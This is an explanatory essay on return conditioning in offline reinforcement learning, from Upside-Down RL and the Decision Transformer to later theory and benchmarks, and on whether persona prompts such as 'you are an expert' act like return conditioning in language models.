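# Return conditioning in sequence models: does a prompt select high-reward behaviour from the training data?

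## What return conditioning is, and why prompts are compared with it

Return conditioning is a way to get good behaviour from a model that learns by imitation. The model is trained on records of mixed quality, each with a score attached, and the user then asks it for the kind of behaviour that earned a high score. Many people think prompts such as "you are an expert" work the same way, by getting a language model that has learned from both good and bad writing to produce the good kind. This explanation requires both that a model can select by quality and that ordinary prompts make it do so, and the first can be true without the second.

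### A chess archive

A model can be trained to predict the text of chess games symbol by symbol, including a tag at the start of each game that gives its result. The training text comes from a large archive of games between players of every strength, from beginners to grandmasters. If a new game begins with the tag for a White win and the model supplies White's moves, its predictions lean towards moves like those in games White won, because those moves followed that tag in training.

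Something close to this existed by January 2020. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) recounts how the blog's author asked the writer Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could learn chess from written game notation. Branwen passed the idea to his collaborator Shawn Presser, who had a version running within a week. Presser's games carried headers with the result and both players' ratings, and at play time he filled in a win and high ratings. (His archive held only fairly strong players, so it was not quite the mixed crowd supposed here.)

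In the chess example, one recorded game is a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens after an action, and the *return* is the total reward over the trajectory. In chess the reward is zero until the game ends, so the return is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. In a video game or a robot run, there are rewards along the way, and the *return-to-go* is the total still to be collected at a given moment. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recorded actions, good and bad, which in the chess example is all the players together.

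In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error, adjusting its actions according to the rewards it collects. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning to act well from a fixed archive, with no new trials. The simplest way to use such an archive is *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions regardless of their return. A model trained this way on the chess archive, without the result tags, will play like the typical player in it.

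*Conditioning* means predicting only from the cases in which some stated fact holds. Suppose 1,000 archived games reach the same position. White pushed a pawn in 900 of them and won 360, and sacrificed a knight in the other 100 and won 80. A behaviour-cloned model plays the sacrifice 10% of the time. Conditioning on a White win leaves only the 440 games that White won. White sacrificed the knight in 80 of those, so the sacrifice's share rises to about 18%. It is still less likely than the pawn push, even though it wins twice as often. Conditioning shifts probability towards better actions, but it does not necessarily choose the best one.

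### Rewards as commands

Two papers proposed the method as a general form of reinforcement learning in December 2019. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed reversing the usual approach, in which a learner predicts rewards and then turns the predictions into actions. His learner would take the reward as an input, in the form of a command such as "get so much reward within so much time".

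The training data for such commands come from the agent's own past experience, so no extra data collection is needed. Between any two past moments, the agent collected some amount of reward in some number of steps, so whatever it did at the earlier moment is a correct response to the command "collect that amount in that many steps". The network trains on every such pair of moments. Schmidhuber estimated that a single trial of 1,000 steps gives about half a million examples, one for each pair. When the agent needs to act, the user or the program gives it an ambitious command, the agent acts on it, and the new experience is added to the training set.

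Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same algorithm and credited Schmidhuber's as concurrent work. Their explanation of the idea is perhaps the clearest. Although a mediocre run is a poor example of how to succeed, it is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre score, so the model can learn from every run if it is also given the score. Their loop draws a target score, lets the agent act with that target, relabels the run with the score it achieved, trains on the relabelled run and then raises the targets. The label is the return in one variant and the *advantage* in another, which measures how much better an action is than the average outcome expected from the same situation.

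Early proposals differed on how much reward to request. Schmidhuber suggested a known upper bound on the reward or, if there was none, something like twice the most the agent had ever collected. Kumar and colleagues were more cautious and requested one standard deviation above the mean of their running target distribution. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, gives a simpler recipe, which is to set the reward input to its maximum. A request far above anything in the data has no examples to support it, and the same concern applies to prompts.

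In both 2019 methods, agents kept collecting experience. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) trace the move to fixed datasets to the Decision Transformer of 2021. It fed returns, situations and actions as one sequence into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Using it clearly resembles prompting, because the user writes a desired return at the front of a sequence and the network continues it.

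### From rewards to prompts

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Its training data include physics answers by professors and by confused first-year students, and it imitates both. A user who wants a professor's answer should therefore write text that such an answer would follow. People usually do this with a *persona prompt*, an instruction that gives the model a role, such as "you are a world-class physicist".

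An early published version of this thinking came out a few months before the Decision Transformer and did not involve rewards. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) pointed out that the only label used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the original source. The model's output is therefore a distribution over the ways any person might continue a prompt, rather than one particular person, and they likened the model to a superposition of authors. They argued that a good prompt must be consistent with the continuation the user wants and inconsistent with those the user does not want.

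One of the paper's example prompts follows a French phrase with the announcement that "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The paper explains this wording as a way to make the task unmistakable, so that the model translates the phrase instead of carrying on in French. After the sentence about the translator, hardly anything except an English translation could reasonably follow. The example and the discussion before it resemble the expert-prompt theory, and the adjectives may have helped too, but the paper's argument is not about the translator's skill.

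They request competence explicitly in another of their prompts, which tells a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question, living or dead, real or fictional. In the printed example, the question is about the alignment of artificial general intelligence, and the machine picks Elon Musk, which surprises the narrator. The continuation fits the story reasonably well, but that doesn't show that the story leads to a better answer.

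Karpathy (2023) brought the explicit language of conditioning to a wide audience with *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference in May 2023. On a slide headed "Condition on good performance", he wrote that language models imitate training sets with "a spectrum of performance qualities" and advised users, "You want to succeed, and you should ask for it." He suggested the wordings "You are a leading expert on this topic" and "Pretend you have IQ 120".

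On stage, Karpathy explained the reasoning. The training data might contain both a student's completely wrong solution and an expert's correct one, and a model that isn't asked for quality has to spread its probability over both. He also warned against asking for too much, because an IQ of 400 might lie outside the data or, worse, match the science fiction in it. Return conditioning raises the same question about how large a return to request, and the parallel suggests he meant the analogy fairly seriously.

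The advice spread without its caveats. In *Build Talk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one listener's main lesson was that the model has to be able to produce very bad answers as well as very good ones, so it helps to ask how someone with Richard Feynman's gift for communication would teach the subject. Carlini, building a chess bot on a general language model in 2023, headed his games with the names of Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and ratings of 2900 and 2800. He said this probably did not matter much, but he had not run the comparison to check. Many expert prompts must have begun as similar low-effort precautions.

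Some writers on AI alignment wanted to make the analogy literal. They proposed collecting human ratings of text, putting each rating before its text, training a model on the result and prompting it with a high rating. One commenter, unhappy that assistant models had all settled into an evasive, clerk-like manner, recommended more conditioning in the style of the Decision Transformer as a remedy. The people who considered both prompting and return conditioning thus proposed adding ratings, rather than assuming that ordinary text already had them.

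### The missing label

The main gap in the analogy is that ordinary text carries no reward label. In the chess archive, every game gives the correct result in the same place and notation. A page of physics from the web has only clues to its quality, such as the spelling, the notation, the name of the journal and the tone of the replies. Training a model to predict text may teach it to use these clues, because knowing how able an author is helps to predict what they write next. The *latent quality* of a text is the level of skill that a model infers in this way, without a label. A *quality label* is a token or tag that someone has put in the training data to state how good the attached text or action is.

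Return labels and claims of expertise also differ in who writes them and when. A chess result appears at the top of the record, but someone enters it after the game. In the 2019 papers, the program likewise computes returns in hindsight from what really happened. An author who writes "I am an expert" makes the claim about himself before doing the work, and nobody checks it. How well such phrases predict good work depends on who uses them in the training data. The people who announce their expertise in the first line may not be the ones with the most of it, and many fictional geniuses write nonsensical equations.

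A label is also not enough by itself, because a network can ignore it. Kumar and colleagues had a true score for every run, and they still designed their network to multiply the score into each intermediate layer, partly to prevent this. A few words at the top of a long prompt have no similar safeguard against being ignored.

Most people who type "you are an expert" are using a model that has been through *post-training*, the later training, by examples and by reinforcement learning, that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Karpathy's slides describe the reinforcement stage: the developers sample answers, score them, and raise or lower the probability of the tokens in each answer according to its score. If this works, bad answers are already rare before the user asks for a good one, which leaves less for a prompt to select from. Schmidhuber had noticed a small version of this effect.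 He wrote that dropping the less rewarding trials from the training set makes the agent lean towards recent successes, but risks making it forget how to obey a command for low reward. Karpathy's argument is about imitation of a mixed training set, but the model he recommended to his audience, GPT-4, had been through post-training.

### Three claims that can be tested

"Prompts work like return conditioning" is too loose to test as it stands. It breaks into three claims.

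1. The model infers a quality level from context, and its own output follows that level.
2. Stated competence, as in a persona prompt, raises the level.
3. Visible errors, whether the user's or the model's own, lower it.

The claim about inference could be true even if the one about stated competence is false. For example, a chess model might infer the players' strength from their moves and ignore the ratings in the header. A test has to vary the evidence of skill, keep the problem the same, and measure whether the quality of the continuation changes. A change in style isn't enough, because a model prompted with "world-class physicist" can use longer words and sound more confident without giving more correct answers.

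The obvious way to test a persona that claims competence is to ask the same questions with and without it and compare the scores. A higher score could still have more than one cause. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that benchmarks separate failed attempts from cases where the model never attempted the task, because a clearer prompt can raise the average just by getting the model to attempt the task more often. Some prompts also lead the model to write out more intermediate steps. Karpathy's example of conditioning on a right answer asked for step-by-step work "to be sure we have the right answer", so a better score could come from either the request for correctness or the extra working.

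Errors in the context raise a similar difficulty, because they can lead a model to make mistakes even if it has inferred nothing about the author. If an earlier line of a calculation gives 7 × 8 as 54, a model that uses that line will get the wrong total. It might also copy the pattern of mistakes. A cleaner test puts the errors in separate questions whose answers the new question does not use, and compares the result with that from a context of the same length in which those answers are correct. The model could still be copying if the new mistakes are of the same kind as the old ones, so the strongest evidence would be mistakes of one kind followed by more mistakes of another kind.

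## What conditioning on a high return selects, in theory

In the chess archive, the knight sacrifice won twice as often as the pawn push, but a model prompted for a White win played the sacrifice only 18% of the time. The 18% follows from a short formula that also accounts for most of the known limits of return conditioning.

### The reweighting formula

Write *s* for the situation, *a* for an action, *g* for the return, and β(a | s) for the behaviour policy, meaning how often the recorded players chose *a* in situation *s*. Suppose a model learns to predict actions from situations and returns, with unlimited data and enough capacity. It ends up with P(a | s, g), the share of cases in which the players had chosen *a*, among those where *g* followed. The chance that *a* and *g* occur together in *s* is β(a | s) × P(g | s, a). Dividing by the overall chance of *g* gives the conditioned policy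 π:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The conditioned policy follows from Bayes' rule, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues base their analysis on it. The rule multiplies each action's recorded probability by a factor, which is above 1 for actions that lead to the requested return more often than average. For the knight sacrifice, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.44, or about 0.18.

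The behaviour policy stays in the formula as a multiplier, so a popular but mediocre move keeps its head start. And if the recorded players never chose an action, its probability is zero whatever return the user requests. Conditioning reweights recorded behaviour and invents none. (A real network may still produce an unrecorded action, because networks generalise in ways the formula leaves out, but the formula gives no reason to expect a good one.)

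### How much conditioning gains

When each run either succeeds or fails, conditioning on success gives a policy that imitates only the actions taken in successful runs. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this policy, if learned exactly, never has a lower chance of success than the behaviour policy.

The size of the gain depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo takes the success rates of the available actions, weighted by how often the behaviour policy chooses each, and divides their standard deviation by their mean. The square of that ratio, which he calls *action-influence*, equals the relative improvement when conditioning changes only the choice in that situation. In the chess position it is 0.074, so conditioning on a win should raise White's winning rate by 7.4%, from 44% to 47.3%, if the rest of the game goes as before. Always sacrificing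 the knight would raise it to 80%.

In Russo's own, more extreme example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the recorded player chooses each equally often. Conditioning on success raises the better action's share from 50% to 50.5%, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. Anyone with enough data could see which action was better and always choose it.

He also showed that, to a first approximation, the conditioned policy is the best one within a certain χ² divergence of the recorded behaviour. This distance measure heavily penalises putting probability on rare actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 always succeeds and all the others succeed 1% of the time. Conditioning on success makes the perfect action about a hundred times as likely, but the model still chooses it only about 1% of the time. If excellent answers are that rare in a training set, a single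 request for success will mostly produce ordinary successes.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analysed repeating this procedure, with each improved policy generating new runs and the successful ones becoming the next training set. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the policy's value converges to the best achievable using only actions that the initial policy sometimes takes, since repetition never introduces new actions.

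In the chess position, each round doubles the odds of the sacrifice if the winning rates stay at 40% and 80%. The sacrifice's share reaches 31% after two rounds and 99% after ten. With Russo's two nearly equal actions, reaching 99% would take about 230 rounds. A prompt is more like a single round, since the model conditions on it once and nobody retrains the model on the result.

### When the model delivers the return it is asked for

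When returns can take many values, the user has to choose one to request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits how far the achieved return can fall short of the requested one. It applies to runs of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and it has three assumptions.

1. *Return coverage.* From every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the recorded runs achieve the requested return.
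2. *Near determinism.* After any action, the reward and next situation are the expected ones except with probability at most ε.
3. *Consistency.* After each reward, the program subtracts that reward from the request, so that it always asks for exactly what remains.

The average requested return then exceeds the average return obtained by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The proof is easiest to follow when the environment is deterministic. The requested return falls by exactly the reward received at each step, so when the reweighting formula is multiplied over a run, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next. The product is the recorded probability of the whole action sequence, divided by the share of runs that achieved the requested return. Any sequence that would miss that return gets probability zero. The model therefore samples from the recorded action sequences that earn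 the requested return, in proportion to their recorded probabilities.

Randomness can disrupt this at any of the H steps, and each disruption can lower the return by up to H, which gives the H². The 1/α appears because dividing by the frequency of a rare return magnifies small errors.

With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps and the same values of ε and α, the bound is 120, which exceeds the maximum possible return of 100, so the bound is uninformative. If ε is zero, the shortfall is zero at any length. In that case, a user who requests the best achievable return gets an optimal policy, provided that some recorded runs from each start already achieved that return, which is a demanding condition.

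### Asking for luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a small lottery to show the effect of randomness. With its ε set to 0.1, one action always gives a return of 0.9, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The player in the training data chooses each action half the time. A user who wants the best result asks for a return of 1.

The certain payment never produces a return of exactly 1, so the formula gives it probability zero. The model therefore always picks the lottery and earns 0.1 on average, while the recorded player, who chose at random, averaged 0.5. More data would not help, because the model has already learned the conditional probabilities correctly.

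Asking for 0.9 would fix this case, but in another of their examples, where the only returns are 0 and 1, no requested return makes the model reliably choose the good action. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, but the recorded player chose it only 10% of the time. The player chose the bad action, which returns 1 with probability 0.1, 90% of the time. Among runs that returned 1, the two actions are equally common (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.9 × 0.1), so a model asked for 1 chooses each half the time. Its average return is 0.5, which is above the recorded player's 0.18 but well below the 0.9 from always choosing the good action.

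The first lottery is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success does no harm, because the proof requires success to be defined to match what the user wants to maximise. "The return was exactly 1" doesn't match average return. Russo gives a definition that does, in which a run with return 0.9 counts as a success with probability 0.9. With that definition, conditioning on success means the certain payment is chosen 90% of the time, which raises the average return from 0.5 to 0.82.

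A common shortcut is to count every run above some threshold as a success. Russo tests it on an invented problem with 100 actions. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, with results mostly near 0 or 1, and the last reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds work better than the faithful version, because the reliable action exceeds them nearly every time and the others often don't. As the threshold rises further, only the volatile actions can exceed it, and performance falls below that of the recorded behaviour. A sensible threshold is therefore below the maximum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that, in a random environment, asking for a high return favours actions with a high upper tail over those with a high expectation.

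*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling example to show how badly conditioning on a return can fail. One action always pays 1. Another loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1, and it accounts for a third of the recorded runs that returned 1. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, even though the first action guarantees 1.

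Paster and colleagues also proved that a model trained this way reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. Winning a lottery fails this test because the winning runs are the ones where the draw went well, and the model can copy only the decision to buy a ticket.

Their remedy, ESPER, changes the label. One network sorts the recorded runs into clusters, while a second tries to use the cluster labels to predict what the environment will do next. The first network trains to make those labels useless for that prediction, and also to keep them informative about the actions taken. Each run then gets the average return of its cluster in place of its own, so that a lucky gamble and an unlucky one carry the same label. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable average, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect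 Four against a random opponent and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Ordinary return conditioning scored 0.80 and 0.57. (Labelling actions by their advantage is another way to remove some of the luck.)

The luck problem is in one respect milder for language models. Russo points out that writing text is deterministic, because choosing a token just appends it. If a sequence of tokens was a correct proof once, it will be correct again. But noisy human ratings introduce luck, as does anything outside the model that responds to it. Paster and colleagues classify conversation as a random task.

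### Good parts of different runs

Even without randomness, return conditioning has trouble with *stitching*, which means combining the good beginning of one run with the good ending of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a small maze with two entrances, A and B, and a junction reachable from both.

Suppose the training data contains runs through a maze from two starting points, A and B. Half the runs from A go to a junction and take the wrong exit, and the other half go somewhere useless, so all of them earn 0. The runs from B go to the same junction, take the correct exit and earn 1. The data shows how to get from A to the junction and from the junction to the reward. But no run from A earned 1, so a model starting at A has no examples to follow when prompted for a return of 1. If prompted for 0, it goes to the junction half the time and, still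 conditioned on 0, takes the wrong exit.

*Dynamic programming*, the traditional approach in reinforcement learning, solves this easily. It works backwards one step at a time, assigning a value of 1 first to the junction and then to A, because A leads to the junction. Unlike dynamic programming, return conditioning needs a complete successful run, because its label describes the whole remainder of a run.

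Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that return conditioning can fail even if nothing is random and the training data contain every action in every situation. For models that take only the current situation and the return-to-go as input, they constructed two environments with different rewards but identical training data, so any such method must do badly in at least one of them. For Decision Transformers, they used two mediocre runs with the same return but different first actions. No run in the data matches a request for a higher return, and they assumed that the model then mixes the recorded behaviours, so it sometimes starts with the wrong action.

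The same paper has a theorem in favour of return conditioning. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of environments in which a small network of fixed size can represent the best return-conditioned policy, while the network for Q-learning, a standard form of dynamic programming, must grow in proportion to the number of situations. Return conditioning succeeds there because the archive contains expert runs. When an archive has none, they propose creating some by training a model of the environment, generating runs in it and keeping those that beat the best recorded return.

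Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace the failure to the consistency assumption. If the return requested at each step is exactly what remains of the first request, the program is in effect following one recorded run and can't earn more than the best run. In their example, with three recorded runs worth 80, 81 and 75, the most it can earn is 81, although combining actions from different runs would earn more. They propose requesting, at every step, the highest return-to-go recorded from the current situation.

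This helps only partly in the maze. At A the highest recorded return is still 0, so the model reaches the junction only half the time. Once it is there, the requested return is 1 and it takes the right exit. Liu and colleagues prove that an extended version, which chooses the requested return by looking several steps ahead, can reach the best policy that the recorded behaviour supports.

However, the repair makes the problem with luck worse. In the lottery, the highest recorded return is 1, so the new rule conditions on 1 and the policy always buys the ticket. Their theorem that the rule never does worse than ordinary return conditioning can't hold there, since ordinary conditioning on 0.9 earns 0.9. The theorem seems safe to rely on only where outcomes are close to deterministic.

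### Returns too rare to find

The recorded player may be able to achieve the best return, but so rarely that it wouldn't appear in any realistic dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this in an environment with only four states, two actions in each, and no randomness except in the player's choices.

The first choice leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, a correct action earns a reward of 1, but the recorded player takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, a correct action earns ½, and the player takes it 50% of the time. A total return of *k* therefore requires *k* correct actions on the better branch or 2*k* on the worse one. The probabilities of reaching that return are proportional to 0.1 to the power *k* on the better branch and 0.25 to the power *k* on the worse one, so most runs with a moderate positive return come from the worse branch. Conditioning on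 a moderately high return therefore makes the first choice worse.

Only a return above H/2 identifies the better branch, because the worse branch cannot produce one. The probability of such a run is at most about 1 in 10^(H/2), so for runs of 20 steps, an archive would need around ten billion runs to be likely to contain one. Dynamic programming requires only data in which each action has been tried in each situation.

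Even with decent coverage, the guarantees improve slowly with more data. In the paper's bound for finite datasets, the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs. Liu and colleagues get the same rate for their method but suspect a better proof would improve it.

### The version for prompts

A persona prompt does not state a return, so the reweighting formula doesn't apply to it directly, but the maze example suggests how to adapt it. A Decision Transformer also reads the history of the run, and a history that starts at A identifies the run as one of those that end badly. Even if the program switches its requested return to 1 at the junction, the model has no example of a run from A taking the right exit. It has in effect inferred which of two sources it is continuing. A language model may likewise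 infer from a prompt what kind of author is writing.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalised this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs its text, such as the format of a short biography. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is an average over the possible concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt.

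Replacing the concept with latent quality *q*, the author's level of skill, gives the formula behind the expert-prompt theory:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(q | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, q)

where the sum runs over the levels of quality. A claim of expertise is supposed to work by changing the weights p(q | prompt). By Bayes' rule, the claim multiplies the weight of each level in proportion to how often authors at that level make such claims. This is the same reweighting as before, applied to authors instead of actions.

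The substitution goes beyond what Xie and colleagues proved. Their theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, that the right concept is among those in training, and that the examples distinguish it clearly enough from the others. Their synthetic documents varied in concept but not in author skill. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several later papers that extend the Bayesian account or test it on simple function families. This work supports the idea that models infer a task, but not yet that they infer an author's skill.

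### Invented numbers for experts and novices

The formula still has consequences that are easy to miss without numbers. In this invented example, every author is either an expert, who answers correctly 90% of the time, or a novice, who does so 50% of the time. An expert's text is twice as likely as a novice's to contain a claim of expertise and one fifth as likely to contain a visible error. The model samples its answer from the mixture of the two, and the claim or error affects the answer only by changing the inferred level of skill.

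| Weight on experts before the evidence | Accuracy with no evidence | After a claim of expertise | After a visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| 95% | 88% | 89.0% | 81.7% |

In the first row, the odds of an expert start at 30 to 70. The claim doubles them to 60 to 70, a probability of about 46%. Accuracy is then 0.46 × 90% + 0.54 × 50%, or about 68.5%. The error cuts the odds to 6 to 70, a probability of about 8%.

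In the second row the claim adds 1 point and the error takes away more than 6. Part of this asymmetry comes from the assumption that an error is stronger evidence than a claim. To remove that part, suppose the claim is five times as likely from an expert. It then adds 1.6 points in the second row, so most of the asymmetry remains. In the first row the equally strong claim raises the odds of an expert to 150 to 70 and accuracy from 62% to 77.3%, a gain of about 15 points, while the error costs 9, so the asymmetry reverses. What matters is where the model starts. If it already treats the author as an expert, a claim has almost nothing left to change, but an error still has a long way to pull it down. A model whose post-training has made good answers the default would presumably be closer to the second row. (Reinforcement learning reweights behaviour by a similar formula.)

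However strongly a prompt claims that an expert wrote the answer, accuracy can't exceed the experts' 90%, so in the second row such a prompt can add at most 2 points. Conditioning an ideal model on a truthful label of the answer itself, such as "this answer is correct", would also remove the experts' mistakes, which conditioning on "an expert wrote this" keeps.

The ceiling depends on how answers are sampled. A model that always gives its most probable answer could beat every author in the mixture. If the novices' wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, the right answer may be the most common one on every question, even without an expert prompt. Claiming expertise in the prompt would then improve the model's accuracy less than the table suggests.

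The factor of two for the claim is a guess that the theory does not determine. If novices announce their expertise as often as experts do, the factor is 1 and the claim has no effect. If they do it twice as often, the claim lowers accuracy in the first row from 62% to 57%. The factor for errors has a firmer basis within the example, since experts answer wrongly 10% of the time and novices 50%, a ratio of one fifth. A correct answer in the prompt is 1.8 times as likely from an expert, so it raises the odds of an expert nearly as much as the claim does, and about three correct answers offset one wrong one.

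## Offline reinforcement learning experiments with an explicit return

The table of experts and novices used invented numbers, and the formulas behind it assumed exact learning from unlimited data. Offline reinforcement learning experiments train real networks on limited data, and an experimenter can request any return and measure the return the model achieves.

### How the Decision Transformer works

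*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned each recorded run into a sequence with three tokens per time step: the return-to-go, the situation and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the run, so a three-step run with rewards of 2, 0 and 5 has returns-to-go of 7, 5 and 5. Its sequence starts with 7, the first situation and the first action, followed by 5 and the second situation. The sequence leaves out the individual rewards because they describe past steps, and the model has to choose actions based on future reward.

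The network reads only the last *K* steps, or 3*K* tokens. *K* was 20 for the simulated running tasks and 30 or 50 for Atari video games. The model predicts each action at the position of the corresponding situation. A mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so the model can use the return-to-go, the situation and the recent history, but not the action it has to predict.

The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the recorded actions. When the action is a choice among buttons, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded button. For continuous actions, such as the force at a robot's joint, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Squared error teaches a network the average recorded action for each return, rather than the full distribution in the reweighting formula.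 (If half the successful runs passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action drives into it.) Neither loss favours high returns. The preference for them enters only at test time, in a loop:

1. The user writes a requested return, and the environment supplies the starting situation.
2. The model predicts an action, and the program carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the reward received from the request.
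4. The program adds the reduced request and the new situation to the sequence, drops anything older than *K* steps, and returns to step 2.

A model asked for 90 points in the game Breakout is asked for 89 after it earns 1 point. This subtraction is the consistency condition in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem.

### Scores against value-based methods

Chen and colleagues compared their model mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a form of Q-learning that keeps its value estimates low so that it doesn't overrate actions the dataset hardly covers. They also compared it with plain behaviour cloning.

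The Atari experiments used 500,000 steps from each of four games, 1% of what an earlier learning agent had recorded in each game. The Decision Transformer scored about the same as CQL in three of the games but far lower in Qbert, where it scored 15 and CQL scored 104 on a scale where 100 is a professional gamer's score.

D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, includes three simulated running bodies: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. For each body, the "medium" dataset comes from one mediocre policy, the "medium-replay" dataset contains everything an agent did while learning to reach that level, and the "medium-expert" dataset mixes mediocre and expert runs. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 across these nine datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain behaviour cloning.

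The lead over CQL disappeared when CQL was run on corrected data. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an earlier version of the datasets with known faults. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) ran CQL on the corrected version in *RvS*, and it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets.

The method's clearest advantage was in Key-to-Door, a grid game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, then crosses an empty room, and earns a reward at the door in the last room only if it has the key. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. Trained only on 10,000 random walks, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. CQL must pass the value of the key back step by step through the empty room, whereas a return label links the outcome directly to what the agent did in the first room. If the grid responds predictably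 to moves, exact conditioning on success would succeed every time, which is close to the Decision Transformer's result.

### Does conditioning do more than filter?

Cloning only the better runs, with no return label, is much simpler and could give the same results. Chen and colleagues tested this by ranking the data by return and cloning only the best 10%, 25% or 40%.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Cloning the best runs | Cloning everything | CQL |
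|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, medium and medium-replay | 56.1 | 56.7 | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 runs | 71.8% | 69.9% | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 runs | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |

"The best runs" means the top 10% in D4RL and Atari and the successful runs in Key-to-Door. (The D4RL row also includes a small arm-reaching task.)

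On D4RL and Key-to-Door, filtered behaviour cloning performs almost exactly as well as return conditioning. In Key-to-Door, it came within two points of return conditioning even with a dataset of 1,000 random walks, which should include only about 30 successes.

On Atari, the Decision Transformer beat cloning everything in three games out of four. Both models had the same network and the same data, so this comparison is a better measure of what the return label adds than the comparison with cloning only the best 10%. The top 10% of this small archive is only 50,000 steps, and cloning everything beat cloning the best 10% in all four games, so the filtered model seems to have failed mainly for lack of data. Chen and colleagues credit conditioning instead, arguing that their model uses the poor runs to generalise better. The lead over cloning everything is encouraging but not firm, because there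 were only three training runs per game and a spread of nearly 100 points in Breakout.

History may have mattered more than the return. When Chen and colleagues cut the context to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. In all four games, this single-step model, which was still given a return, did worse than the cloned model, which had history but no return. The situation token already contained several successive frames, so even a single step showed which way the ball was moving. Chen and colleagues suggest that, with data from many policies, the history lets the transformer identify which policy it is continuing. That is close to inferring latent quality, though they did not test this explanation.

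### Requested and achieved returns

A return-conditioned model is supposed to produce a range of policies, from poor to excellent, whereas filtering the training data produces only one. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the requested return and recording the average return the model achieved. Requested and achieved returns were strongly correlated on every task they plotted, and nearly equal in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker.

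Emmons and colleagues found a much less smooth relationship between requested and achieved return. They conditioned a simpler network on return and trained it on Walker's medium-expert data, which contains one cluster of mediocre runs and one of expert runs. The model earned about 70 when the requested return was 100, and about 105 when it was 110. Whatever the request, the model reproduced one cluster or the other and never anything in between. Nobody could have known the threshold between the two without trying different values in the simulator.

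A more recent test by Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, was even less favourable. They ran several versions of the Decision Transformer with requested returns spaced 100 points apart, averaging 30 runs for each. They found large gaps between the requested and achieved returns, and in HalfCheetah the request made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues had reported a near-perfect match in HalfCheetah using medium-replay data. The kind of dataset may explain part of the disagreement, because data recorded from one mediocre policy covers a narrow range of returns, but this is a guess.

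Yang and Zhang also point out that a model can score well without following the requested return. Some later versions add a learned value function that pushes every action towards a higher estimated value. This improves the top score but makes the model play at about the same level whatever return the user requests. Yang and Zhang instead penalise the model only when a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, and they report much closer control with competitive scores. Control may not matter to a user who only wants the best behaviour, but showing that the model uses the request as a scale requires testing low and middling requests as well as high ones.

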